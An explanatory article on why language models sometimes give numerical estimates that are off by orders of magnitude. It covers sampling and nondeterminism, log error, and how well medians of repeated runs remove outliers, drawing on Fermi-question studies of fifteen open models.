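# Wildly wrong numerical estimates from language models, and the use of repeated runs and medians to remove them

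## What a numerical estimate from a language model is, and how its error is measured

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. People routinely ask them for numbers, such as a population, the cost of a building project or the carbohydrate in a meal. Some answers are tens, thousands or even millions of times too high or too low. A wildly wrong answer usually looks like a good one, with a unit and perhaps a line of reasoning, so readers have little warning that it is wrong.

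In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 Fermi questions, from a set published by Kalyan and colleagues in 2021, to 15 freely downloadable models. A Fermi question asks for a quantity, such as the amount of coffee people drank at a 2019 conference, that people can only estimate, usually by multiplying several rough guesses. One of the prompts asked for a single number, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and at most four lines of reasoning. Software could read a number from at least 98.5% of each model's replies. The worst of those numbers missed the true value by 142 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10<sup>142</sup>. (Physicists put the number of atoms in the observable universe at roughly 10<sup>80</sup>.) These were small and medium-sized models with their extended reasoning switched off, so the figure does not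 describe the best current systems, but it does show that an answer can have the requested form and still be wrong by an enormous factor.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes a number the same way it writes other text, one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

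The formula contains a setting, the temperature, that controls how much randomness enters each draw. If token *i* has the score *y<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "about 3" and the next token can only be "million", with a score of 2, or "billion", with a score of 0. A single draw then decides between two answers that differ by a factor of 1,000. The model writes "billion" 12% of the time at temperature 1, 27% at temperature 2, and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

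A model usually makes many such draws before it reaches the number. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of 20 tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so a model that starts on the coffee question by assuming two cups per delegate per day will go on differently from one that starts by guessing the catering budget.

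A language model can give different answers to the same question, so someone who asks once sees one draw from a distribution of possible answers. A run is one independent answer to a fixed question, given in a fresh context. An outlier run is one whose answer lies far from the model's other answers to the same question. Answers rarely repeat word for word. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, found that at most 0.062% of pairs of answers had identical text. Differently worded answers can still contain the same number.

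### Recall, calculation and estimation

People often call a bad number from a model a hallucination, but researchers have not settled on a definition. *Benford's Curse* (2025) defines the term broadly to include miscounting, miscopied figures and fabricated values. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) uses it for plausible but incorrect values, such as a model's figure of 6% for Philippine economic growth in 2024 when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. For wildly wrong estimates, it is more useful to define a hallucinated number narrowly, as one that has the form of a fact or a calculation but no adequate basis.

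That definition depends on where a number came from, not on how accurate it is. An invented growth rate may happen to be close to the official one, and a careful estimate based on poor assumptions can be ten times too high without being invented. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that scholars, working in their own fields, examined a system that answered questions about research papers and found performance metrics and percentage differences that the source documents did not support. Some of the wrong explanations were consistent enough to look credible to a non-expert.

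How a number can be checked depends on the kind of question. A reader can check a recalled fact, such as the population of Peru, in a reference work, and a calculation, such as 17% of 4,250, with a calculator. Neither works for an estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference, because no table lists the answer and the difficulty lies in choosing what to multiply. Real requests often combine all three. For the coffee question, a model may recall the attendance, estimate the cups per person and then multiply.

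Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether language models estimate better when software does the arithmetic. In one arm of their experiment, the models listed the factors and software multiplied them. The error of three models' combined estimates rose by an average of 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute the errors mainly to the models choosing wrong factors rather than to faulty arithmetic. The product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuitive guess.

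### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but hosted models, which people reach over the internet, still vary between runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%. GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models about compass directions and found no combination of settings that made all six repeatable. Both groups got repeatable answers from a small Llama 3 model that they ran on their own hardware.

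Other measurements on models of that generation also found variation at temperature zero, but in widely differing amounts. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) had four models look for the faulty lines in computer programs 13 times at temperature zero, and they gave more than one answer in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero and 99% at temperature 0.7. Setting the temperature to zero therefore reduces variation in models that apply the setting.

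Many newer models do not. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini models, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement. No deployment repeated all its outputs, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and the four Gemini deployments accept the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). The one model in Suzuki's study that did run at temperature zero without reasoning, Claude Haiku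 4.5, still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own interface, but on none through Amazon's.

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which has limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>. The computer returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

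Thinking Machines Lab traced the change in the order of addition between identical requests to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software picks the order partly by the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. Blackwell and colleagues suspected the unpredictable timing of processors working in parallel, a common explanation at the time. The lab showed that this timing is not enough to explain the variation, since a graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

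The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two texts differed from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 are sensitive to these differences, while those near 0 or 1 are almost unaffected. Long chains of reasoning contain many near-ties. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9% across the 12 combinations of hardware and batch size that Yuan and colleagues tried. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, the standard deviation fell to zero.

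A software change can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. Suzuki repeated the comparison on one server with eight simultaneous senders. The output varied on 58 of 70 requests without the fixed-order routines and on none with them. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence that batching causes the variation.

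*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that operators of serving software have begun to adopt such routines, but the routines are slower. Suzuki's test took 18% longer with them. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut its batch's throughput by 56%, which may be why services for the public seldom offer the option. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) considers a different approach, training the model so that fewer tokens come close to a tie.

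### Log error and relative error

Relative error, the size of the miss divided by the true value, works well for small misses, such as a 20% error in a drug dose. For misses by a factor of ten or more, it has a serious defect: it gives very different scores to equally bad overestimates and underestimates. Suppose the true value is 1,000, and one run answers 100,000 while another answers 10. Both are wrong by a factor of 100, but the relative error is 99,000 / 1,000 = 99 for the high answer and 990 / 1,000 = 0.99 for the low one.

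Relative error has no upper limit for overestimates but stays below 1 for positive underestimates. Overestimates will therefore account for almost all of an average of relative errors, and a model could score respectably by answering every question with a number close to zero.

Log error treats the two directions alike. It is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus the base-10 logarithm of the true value:

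$$e = \log_{10}(\text{estimate}) - \log_{10}(\text{true value})$$

The result counts orders of magnitude, and its sign gives the direction.

| Estimate (true value 1,000) | Relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 99 | +2 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | +3 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if its log error is between −0.5 and +0.5, which means it is within a factor of about 3.2 of the true value. They call an answer catastrophic if its log error is below −2 or above +2. For their main average, they cap each error at 5 so that a single error of 142 doesn't outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

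Log error is undefined for zero or negative quantities, so Fortuna and Bertalanič kept only the 529 of 557 questions that had a positive, finite answer. It also makes moderate mistakes look small. For example, a 20% overdose has a log error of 0.08.

### Run-to-run spread and shared error

Suppose the true value is 100 and four runs of one model give 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Their log errors are 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0. The answers differ from one another by up to a factor of ten, which is the run-to-run spread. They are also all too high, by an average of 1.5 orders of magnitude. This average is the shared error, which is common to every run of the model on this question. The log errors of the four runs deviate from it by −0.5, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.5. Averaging the answers on a logarithmic scale cancels these deviations but not the shared error, so the combined estimate is about 3,200,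 or about 32 times the true value.

A second model answers the same question with 32, 63, 160 and 320. These answers are spread about as widely as the first model's, but they fall on both sides of the truth, and the same averaging gives about 101. Only the second model gains much from repetition, and this can't be seen from the spread of the answers, which makes both models look about equally uncertain.

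Perfect agreement between runs doesn't show that an estimate is accurate either. A model that answers 10,000 in every run has no spread and a shared error of +2. Temperature zero and fixed-order arithmetic could produce this result, since they make runs alike without making them right. Suzuki notes that the repeatable system in that study would still be wrong if it exactly reproduced a wrong assessment. Anyone can measure the spread by asking again, but measuring the shared error requires the true value, which people who ask for an estimate seldom have.

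## What the median of repeated runs can and cannot remove

Suppose a factory uses 40,000 litres of water a day, and five runs of a model estimate 30,000, 38,000, 45,000, 52,000 and 40,000,000 litres. The first four estimates are reasonable, but the fifth is 1,000 times too high, perhaps because the model wrote "million" instead of "thousand".

The mean of the five answers is about 8.03 million, 200 times too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, is about 161,000, or four times too high. The median, or middle value, is 45,000, which is 12.5% too high.

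The median works well here because it depends on the order of the answers, not their size. If the wild answer had been 40 billion instead of 40 million, the mean would have risen to about 8 billion and the geometric mean to about 639,000, but the median would still be 45,000. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order, so with an odd number of runs, the median comes from the same run on both scales.

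### How many bad runs each rule tolerates

Statisticians compare ways of combining values by their breakdown point, the share of the values that must be arbitrarily wrong before the result can be arbitrarily wrong too. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one sufficiently extreme answer can move it anywhere. So does the geometric mean, although an extreme answer moves it less. One run off by a factor *F* shifts the geometric mean of *n* runs by a factor of *F*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. A run 1,000 times too high therefore raises the geometric mean by a factor of about four with five runs and about two with ten.

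The median has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for a rule of this kind. With five runs it tolerates two wild answers, and with three runs only one. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives the same limit for panels of three language models that grade text. Its rule, a version of the median for lists of several scores, still works with one corrupted grader but not with two.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops a fixed share of the answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest and highest of the five answers leaves three that average 45,000, the same as the median. But if the 52,000 answer had been 52 million, one wild answer would remain after trimming, and the trimmed mean would be about 13.4 million, while the median would still be 45,000.

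The mode is the most frequent answer. It suits answers that come from a short list, such as units or small whole numbers, but helps little in the factory example, where all five answers differ. One advantage over the median is that it can be right when most runs are wrong, provided the wrong answers differ from each other. If two runs correctly answer 40,000 and the other three answer 900,000, 7 million and 40 million, the mode is 40,000 and the median is 900,000.

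The median resists outliers, but when errors follow a normal distribution, it needs about 57% more runs than the mean to reach the same precision. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compares the mean with robust rules such as the median on a different problem, searching for the best value of a function that can only be measured with noise. How much the robust rules helped depended strongly on the noise. The mean remained a natural choice when extreme values were rare. The robust rules had a clearer advantage under Cauchy noise, in which extreme values are so common that the average of any number of draws is no more reliable than a single draw.

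Numerical estimates from language models can have the same problem with extreme values. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) trained small networks to write numerical predictions one token at a time. They note that such a network may have a tiny probability of writing an enormous number even when all the true values lie in a narrow range, a problem already known from OmniPred, an earlier numerical predictor.

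When wild answers are rare, extra runs can make the mean worse. Suppose that one run in 100 is 1,000 times too high and the rest are about right. The chance of getting at least one wild answer is about 5% in five runs and 63% in a hundred, and a single wild answer in a hundred runs makes their mean about 11 times too high. In Song and Bahri's tests, the error of the mean rose as they drew more samples. They reduced this error by training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote at each position.

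### The chance that the median fails

Let *p* be the probability that a single run on a given question goes wildly wrong. Suppose also that the runs are independent and that the wild answers all err in the same direction. The median of an odd number of runs is then wild whenever more than half of the runs are. For five runs, that means three, four or five wild answers:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

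The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four of the five runs go wrong. For any odd number of runs *n*, the formula is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one run is wild | Median of 3 fails | Median of 5 fails | Median of 15 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |

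When fewer than half of runs give a wild answer, adding runs makes the median less likely to be wrong, and a handful is enough if wild answers are rare. If more than half do, adding runs makes a wrong median more likely, because the median approaches the model's usual answer, which is wrong.

Wild answers distort the median less when some are too high and others too low, because they partly offset each other. If 60% of runs are wild and all err in the same direction, the median of five runs is wild 68% of the time. This falls to 33% if half of the wild runs are too high and half too low, because at least three of the five must then err in the same direction to make the median wild.

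The probability *p* applies to a single question, so an average over many questions can hide whether a median will help. Suppose a model gives wild answers 20% of the time. If it has a 20% chance of a wild answer on every question, a median of five runs cuts the failure rate to 5.8%, and a median of 15 cuts it to 0.4%. If it instead gives wild answers in every run on a fifth of the questions and never on the others, *p* is either 1 or 0 for each question, and the median removes nothing. A test that records one answer per question can't distinguish these two cases.

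### Answers in two clusters

When *p* is close to 50%, the answers may form two groups. Suppose a model confuses thousands and millions about half the time, so that seven of 15 runs answer about 40,000 and eight answer about 40 million. The median is about 40 million, but it would have been about 40,000 if one of those eight runs had given the lower answer. Someone who sees only the median doesn't learn that the runs were almost evenly split.

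With an even number of runs, the median can also be a value that no run produced. If three runs return 40,000 and three return 40 million, most software averages the two middle values and reports about 20 million. Their geometric mean, about 1.26 million, also matches neither group.

It is better to report both groups and find out what separates them. If they differ by a factor of almost exactly 1,000, the cause is probably a mistake about units, which reading the runs' reasoning or checking one outside figure may settle. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) proposes a simple warning sign for answers chosen from a fixed list, which is the share of runs that gave the most common answer minus the share that gave the second most common. A small difference may mean, for instance, that the runs are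 split between litres and millilitres. The paper also counts an amount and its unit as one answer, because choosing the most common number and the most common unit separately could produce a quantity that no run gave.

### When the runs agree on a wrong number

Suppose the factory still uses 40,000 litres, but the five runs give 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5 million. The median is 4.0 million, which is 100 times too high. Because there is no outlier to remove, the mean is also 4.0 million, and the geometric mean and the trimmed mean are only slightly lower.

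Fortuna and Bertalanič show why changing the rule can't help. Write the log error of run *k* as *s* + *u<sub>k</sub>*, where *s* is the shared error and *u<sub>k</sub>* is the run's own deviation from it. Take any rule *g* whose result rises by *a* when every input rises by *a*. The log error of the combined estimate is then

$$g(s+u_1, \ldots, s+u_n) = s + g(u_1, \ldots, u_n)$$

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean of the logarithms all have this property. They can shrink the second term, but they leave *s*, which is about +2 in this example, unchanged however many runs there are. Reducing *s* requires either information from outside the answers, such as a correction learned from questions with known answers, or a change to the model or the prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič's main conclusions stayed the same when they repeated their analysis with the median in place of the geometric mean.

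The agreement between such runs can also give false confidence. Izzard and colleagues, who used GPT-5 mini to build a database of ingredients, compute a confidence score from the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, take the distance of each answer from the median, then take the median of those distances. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + 1.4826 \times \text{MAD} / |\text{median}|}$$

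Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when errors follow a normal distribution. Izzard and colleagues accept a value once its score reaches 0.90.

In the original factory example, the distances from the median are 15,000, 7,000, 0, 7,000 and 39,955,000. The MAD is 7,000 and the score is 0.81, so the method would not yet accept a median that is only 12.5% off. For the five runs near 4 million, the MAD is 200,000 and the score is 0.93, so the method would accept a median that is 100 times too high.

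Izzard and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of a stable answer, not a correct one. Their full system also checks that the figures are consistent, for example that the types of fat in a food add up to its total fat, and searches the web when repeated runs don't settle a value or when it finds a serious inconsistency. They tested it on nutrient amounts for 30 ingredients, using reference values they had researched by hand. The typical error was 38.5% for a single answer, 34.8% for the mean of up to 50 answers, 32.1% for the median and 10.1% for the full system. The test doesn't show how much the checks and searches each contributed, but repetition alone left most of the error.

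### What each summary minimises

Decision theory offers a more formal argument for the median. Suppose that someone must give a single answer and knows the probability of every possible true value. The mean minimises the expected squared error, the median minimises the expected absolute error, and the mode maximises the chance of matching the true value exactly. The median minimises absolute error because raising the answer slightly moves it further from every value below it and closer to every value above it, so the expected error falls until half of the probability lies on each side.

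*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to language models. In its example, a model reads a product review and gives a 30% probability to one star, 30% to three stars and 40% to five. The three summaries compare as follows.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (mean) | 2.76 | 1.44 | 100% |
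| 3 (median) | 2.80 | 1.40 | 70% |
| 5 (mode) | 6.00 | 1.80 | 60% |

Greedy decoding roughly approximates the mode of a model's answers. Lukasik and colleagues therefore recommend regression-aware inference, which draws several answers and combines them with the rule that suits the chosen measure of error. They tested it on Amazon reviews with three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model, using a median of 16 samples weighted by the model's own probabilities. Compared with greedy decoding, the average absolute error fell from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest, whose answers varied less. An answer on a five-star scale can't be 1,000 times too high, so these results provide little evidence about wild outliers.

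The theorem concerns the distribution of the true value, which is unknown. Lukasik and colleagues use the model's own distribution of answers instead, which they consider reasonable because the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data. Song and Bahri note that the rules are optimal if the model's distribution matches the true one perfectly.

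Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, warn that a model trained with cross-entropy loss can still make large errors under the optimal rule. If the correct score is 1, that loss penalises probability placed on 5 no more than probability placed on 2. When the factory runs cluster near 4 million, their median is a poor estimate of the factory's water use, even though it predicts the model's next answer well.

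In some tasks, the target is the model's own distribution of outputs. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), for example, predicts how long a model's response to a prompt will be. The correct answer is a property of the runs themselves, so their median contains no shared error, and the chance that it is misleading falls exponentially as the number of runs grows.

### A procedure for repeated runs

The following procedure suits positive quantities whose estimates may be wrong by orders of magnitude. It adapts the method of Izzard and colleagues by adding logarithms.

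1. Fix the quantity and the unit. "How many litres of water does the factory use per day?" is better than "How much water does the factory use?" Ask for a single number in that unit.
2. Ask the identical question in a fresh context each time, so that no run can copy an earlier answer. Choose an odd number of runs in advance, and at least five.
3. Extract the numbers and compare a few of them with the original replies. Set aside refusals and unreadable replies, but count them, since many refusals suggest that the model lacks the knowledge and many unreadable replies suggest a faulty prompt.
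4. Take the base-10 logarithm of each number. Handle zeros separately, because they have no logarithm and often mean that the thing is absent.
5. Take the median of the logarithms and convert it back.
6. Compute the MAD of the logarithms, and multiply it by 1.4826 to get a measure of the run-to-run spread.
7. Flag any answer more than three times that spread from the median, and read the run that produced it.

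The third step matters because software can also create outliers. An early program by Fortuna and Bertalanič misread some answers written as a number times a power of ten. They were also testing whether models improve when they see each other's answers. In 22.5% of the groups whose members were all the same model, the program showed at least one member a different figure from the one another member had written.

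In the factory example, the median of the logarithms is 4.653 and the MAD is 0.073, which gives a spread of 0.109. The procedure flags the answer of 40 million, whose logarithm is 27 spreads from the median, but not the answer of 30,000, whose logarithm is 1.6 spreads away.

The more familiar test, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, would miss the answer of 40 million because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among *n* values, none can lie more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean. For five runs that limit is 1.79, so the test can never flag anything.

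The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the answers are identical, and the procedure then flags every answer that differs from the median. If three runs give 40,000, one gives 41,000 and one gives 40 million, it flags the harmless 41,000 along with the 40 million. Identical answers are common at low temperatures. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran their models in groups of five at a temperature of 0.4. For five of the 15 models, the middle half of the answers to a typical question had a spread of 0.00 orders of magnitude, so at least three of the five runs gave the same number or nearly so.

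Setting a minimum spread solves the problem. With a minimum of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the procedure flags only answers that differ from the median by more than a factor of two. Raising the temperature also spreads the answers out, but it barely affects accuracy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 on four models, the spread of the middle half of the answers grew from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, while the error of the combined estimates changed by about 1% at most.

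Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids stopping at a point where the answers happen to agree. Izzard and colleagues stop as soon as at least five usable answers reach the required score, and give up after 20 queries. When they extended the series to 50 queries, 21% of the series that had reached the required score within the first 20 ended below it.

A flag is a reason to check a run rather than delete it. The median already limits the influence of an outlier, so deleting one gains little, and the outlier may be the best answer. Suppose the factory actually uses about 40,000 litres of water, but four runs estimate about 4 million and only one estimates 40,000. The procedure would then flag the only correct answer.

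## How often models miss by a factor of a hundred on Fermi questions

Whether repeated runs are worthwhile depends first on how often a single answer is wildly wrong. Questions a model can answer from memory are a poor test of this. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) reports that models asked for the dates of historical events, the ages of celebrities or a country's GDP per person recalled the figures or looked them up. The study used Fermi questions and economic forecasts instead, because they require models to estimate.

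### Two sets of Fermi questions

Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected 928 Fermi questions from web pages, quizzes and olympiads for *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* and called the set realFP. They kept 558 for testing, and Fortuna and Bertalanič took their 529 questions from these. Annotators gave each question supporting facts and a short calculation that leads to the answer. For example, one calculation finds how many jelly beans fill a bucket by dividing the bucket's volume (0.67 cubic feet) by a bean's volume (0.00012 cubic feet), which gives about 5,583.

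The second set comes from Science Olympiad, an American school competition with a Fermi questions event. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 of these questions from a public collection, half for training and half for testing. The answer key gives each answer only as a power of ten.

| Set | Quantity | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| realFP | Jelly beans that fill a bucket | 5,583 |
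| realFP | People in the air over Europe at any moment | 85,090 |
| realFP | Cigarettes smoked in all of history | 1.08 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Science Olympiad | Force on a tennis ball served at 120 mph, in newtons | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| Science Olympiad | Pounds of ants on Earth, if all humans together weigh a trillion pounds | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Science Olympiad | Pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania | 10<sup>13</sup> |

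Kalyan and colleagues borrowed their scoring from the olympiads. An exact answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error costs a third of a point:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\,|e|\right)$$

Answers are scored by their log error, so an answer 100 times off scores 0.33 and one 1,000 or more times off scores 0. In 2021, researchers trained T5, a language model from Google, on Fermi questions. It averaged 0.21 on realFP when it was given only the question and answered directly. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22.

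T5 did even worse, scoring 0.04 or less, when it wrote out a calculation for software to run. One of its rare successes was the question about people in the air over Europe. It multiplied 10,000 airborne people by ten "stations in Europe" to get 100,000, which scored 0.98. The result is nearly right, but it is still a hallucinated number in the narrow sense.

Later models did better. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave the realFP test questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, using prompts of varying detail. Average scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.500. A score of 0.500 corresponds to an average miss of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, when misses beyond three orders are counted as three.

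### Error rates of 15 models

These scores don't show how large the worst misses are, because misses by factors of 1,000 and a trillion both count as zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič recorded the full size of each miss. Most of their 15 models answered each realFP question about 350 times, which gave 2.51 million answers before any model saw another's work. The models have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 11 of them have fewer than 15 billion.

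A single answer was within a factor of 3.2 of the true value on 12% to 34% of the questions, depending on the model. It was more than 100 times too high or too low on 30% to 63%. The median miss across all the models was 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 72. The mean miss was larger, at 3.65 orders of magnitude, because some answers were extreme.

Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Within a factor of 3.2 (realFP) | More than 100 times off (realFP) | Median miss (realFP) | Within a factor of 3.2 (Science Olympiad) |
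|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.3% | 30.5% | 9 times | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.0% | 33.8% | 12 times | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.3% | 40.1% | 25 times | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.9% | 41.8% | 36 times | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.8% | 55.5% | 250 times | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 62.8% | 760 times | 19% |

Even gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the 15 models, was off by a factor of more than 100 almost as often as it got the order of magnitude right. In 8.7% of its answers, it was off by a factor of more than 100 million. Such misses may come largely from a few strange questions. Half of the 529 correct answers are between about 60 and 40 million, but 43 are above 10<sup>15</sup> or below 10<sup>−15</sup>, and the full range is 10<sup>−29</sup> to 10<sup>90</sup>.

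On the 500 Science Olympiad test questions, the models were within a factor of 3.2 on 15% to 46% and more than 100 times off on 17% to 54%. The first range is uncertain because the answer key gives only powers of ten, and sources differ on how it rounds. Fortuna and Bertalanič assume that the key drops the leading digits, so a true value of 8,000 is recorded as 10<sup>3</sup>, and an exactly correct answer appears 0.9 orders of magnitude too high and counts as wrong. Epstein and colleagues describe the key as the closest power of ten, which would shift the errors by about half an order at most, in either direction.

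Partway through the study, Fortuna and Bertalanič replaced their first prompt with one that told the models to break the quantity into factors and watch for dropped or extra powers of ten. In the six models that ran both prompts, the new one lowered the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, with each error capped at five orders. When all 15 models ran with only the new prompt, they were still off by more than a factor of 100 on 31% to 57% of the realFP questions.

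Most of this error recurs in every run of a model on the same question, so a median would leave it in place.

### Small quantities come out too high and large ones too low

On average, all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič describe this as compression toward about 10<sup>6</sup>. To measure it, they fitted a straight line to each model's median log error against the log of the true value, leaving out the 43 questions with extreme answers.

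The slope of the line was negative for every model, between −0.21 and −0.48. The point where the line crosses zero, and the model is neither too high nor too low on average, had a median of 10<sup>6.3</sup>, or about 2 million. For a model with a slope of −0.3 and this crossing point, the expected log error at a true value *y* is

$$e = -0.3\,(\log_{10} y - 6.3)$$

If the true value is 10<sup>12</sup>, the log error is −0.3 × 5.7 = −1.71, so the estimate is about 50 times too low.

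| True value | Expected log error | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.59 | 390 (39 times too high) |
| 1,000 | +0.99 | 9,800 (10 times too high) |
| 2 million | 0 | 2 million |
| 1 billion | −0.81 | 155 million (6 times too low) |
| 1 trillion | −1.71 | 19.5 billion (51 times too low) |

On the same line, the estimates differ by smaller factors than the true quantities do. If two quantities differ by a factor of 1,000, their estimates differ by a factor of only about 126.

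This formula is a poor way to correct a model's answers. The line explains a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's shared error across questions, so most questions lie far from it. The crossing point also ranges from 10<sup>5.5</sup> for one model to 10<sup>16</sup> for another. On the Science Olympiad questions, the slope was again negative for all 15 models, but it was only −0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and almost exactly zero for Qwen3.6 27B, the two most accurate models on that set. Compression may fade as models improve, although these two models still had slopes steeper than −0.2 on realFP.

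Part of the slope has ordinary causes. A program that answers 1,000 to every question has a slope of −1, because it overestimates everything smaller and underestimates everything larger. A model that gives a middling number when it has no basis for an estimate will sometimes show the same pattern. Errors in the answer key also produce a negative slope, because when the key is too high, a correct answer looks like an underestimate of a large quantity.

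People show a milder version of the same tendency. *Crowd control* (2020) compared people's estimates of 36 quantities with the true values and found that the estimates rose by about 0.9 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the true value. For the 15 models on realFP, the rise is between 0.52 and 0.79 orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

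### Compressed number representations as a possible cause

Some researchers have looked for compression inside the models. A model processes text in successive stages, called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can compare the hidden states for different numbers to measure how far apart 10 and 20 are in the model, or 100 and 200.

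AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected these hidden states onto a single line for six small models and measured the gaps between successive powers of ten. Each gap would be ten times the last on an ordinary scale and equal to it on a logarithmic one. The gaps shrank in three models, stayed nearly equal in one and grew slightly in two. This pattern is closer to a logarithmic scale than an ordinary one. But a second way of drawing the line gave faster-growing gaps in every model, and for Mistral 7B they grew at least as fast as on an ordinary scale.

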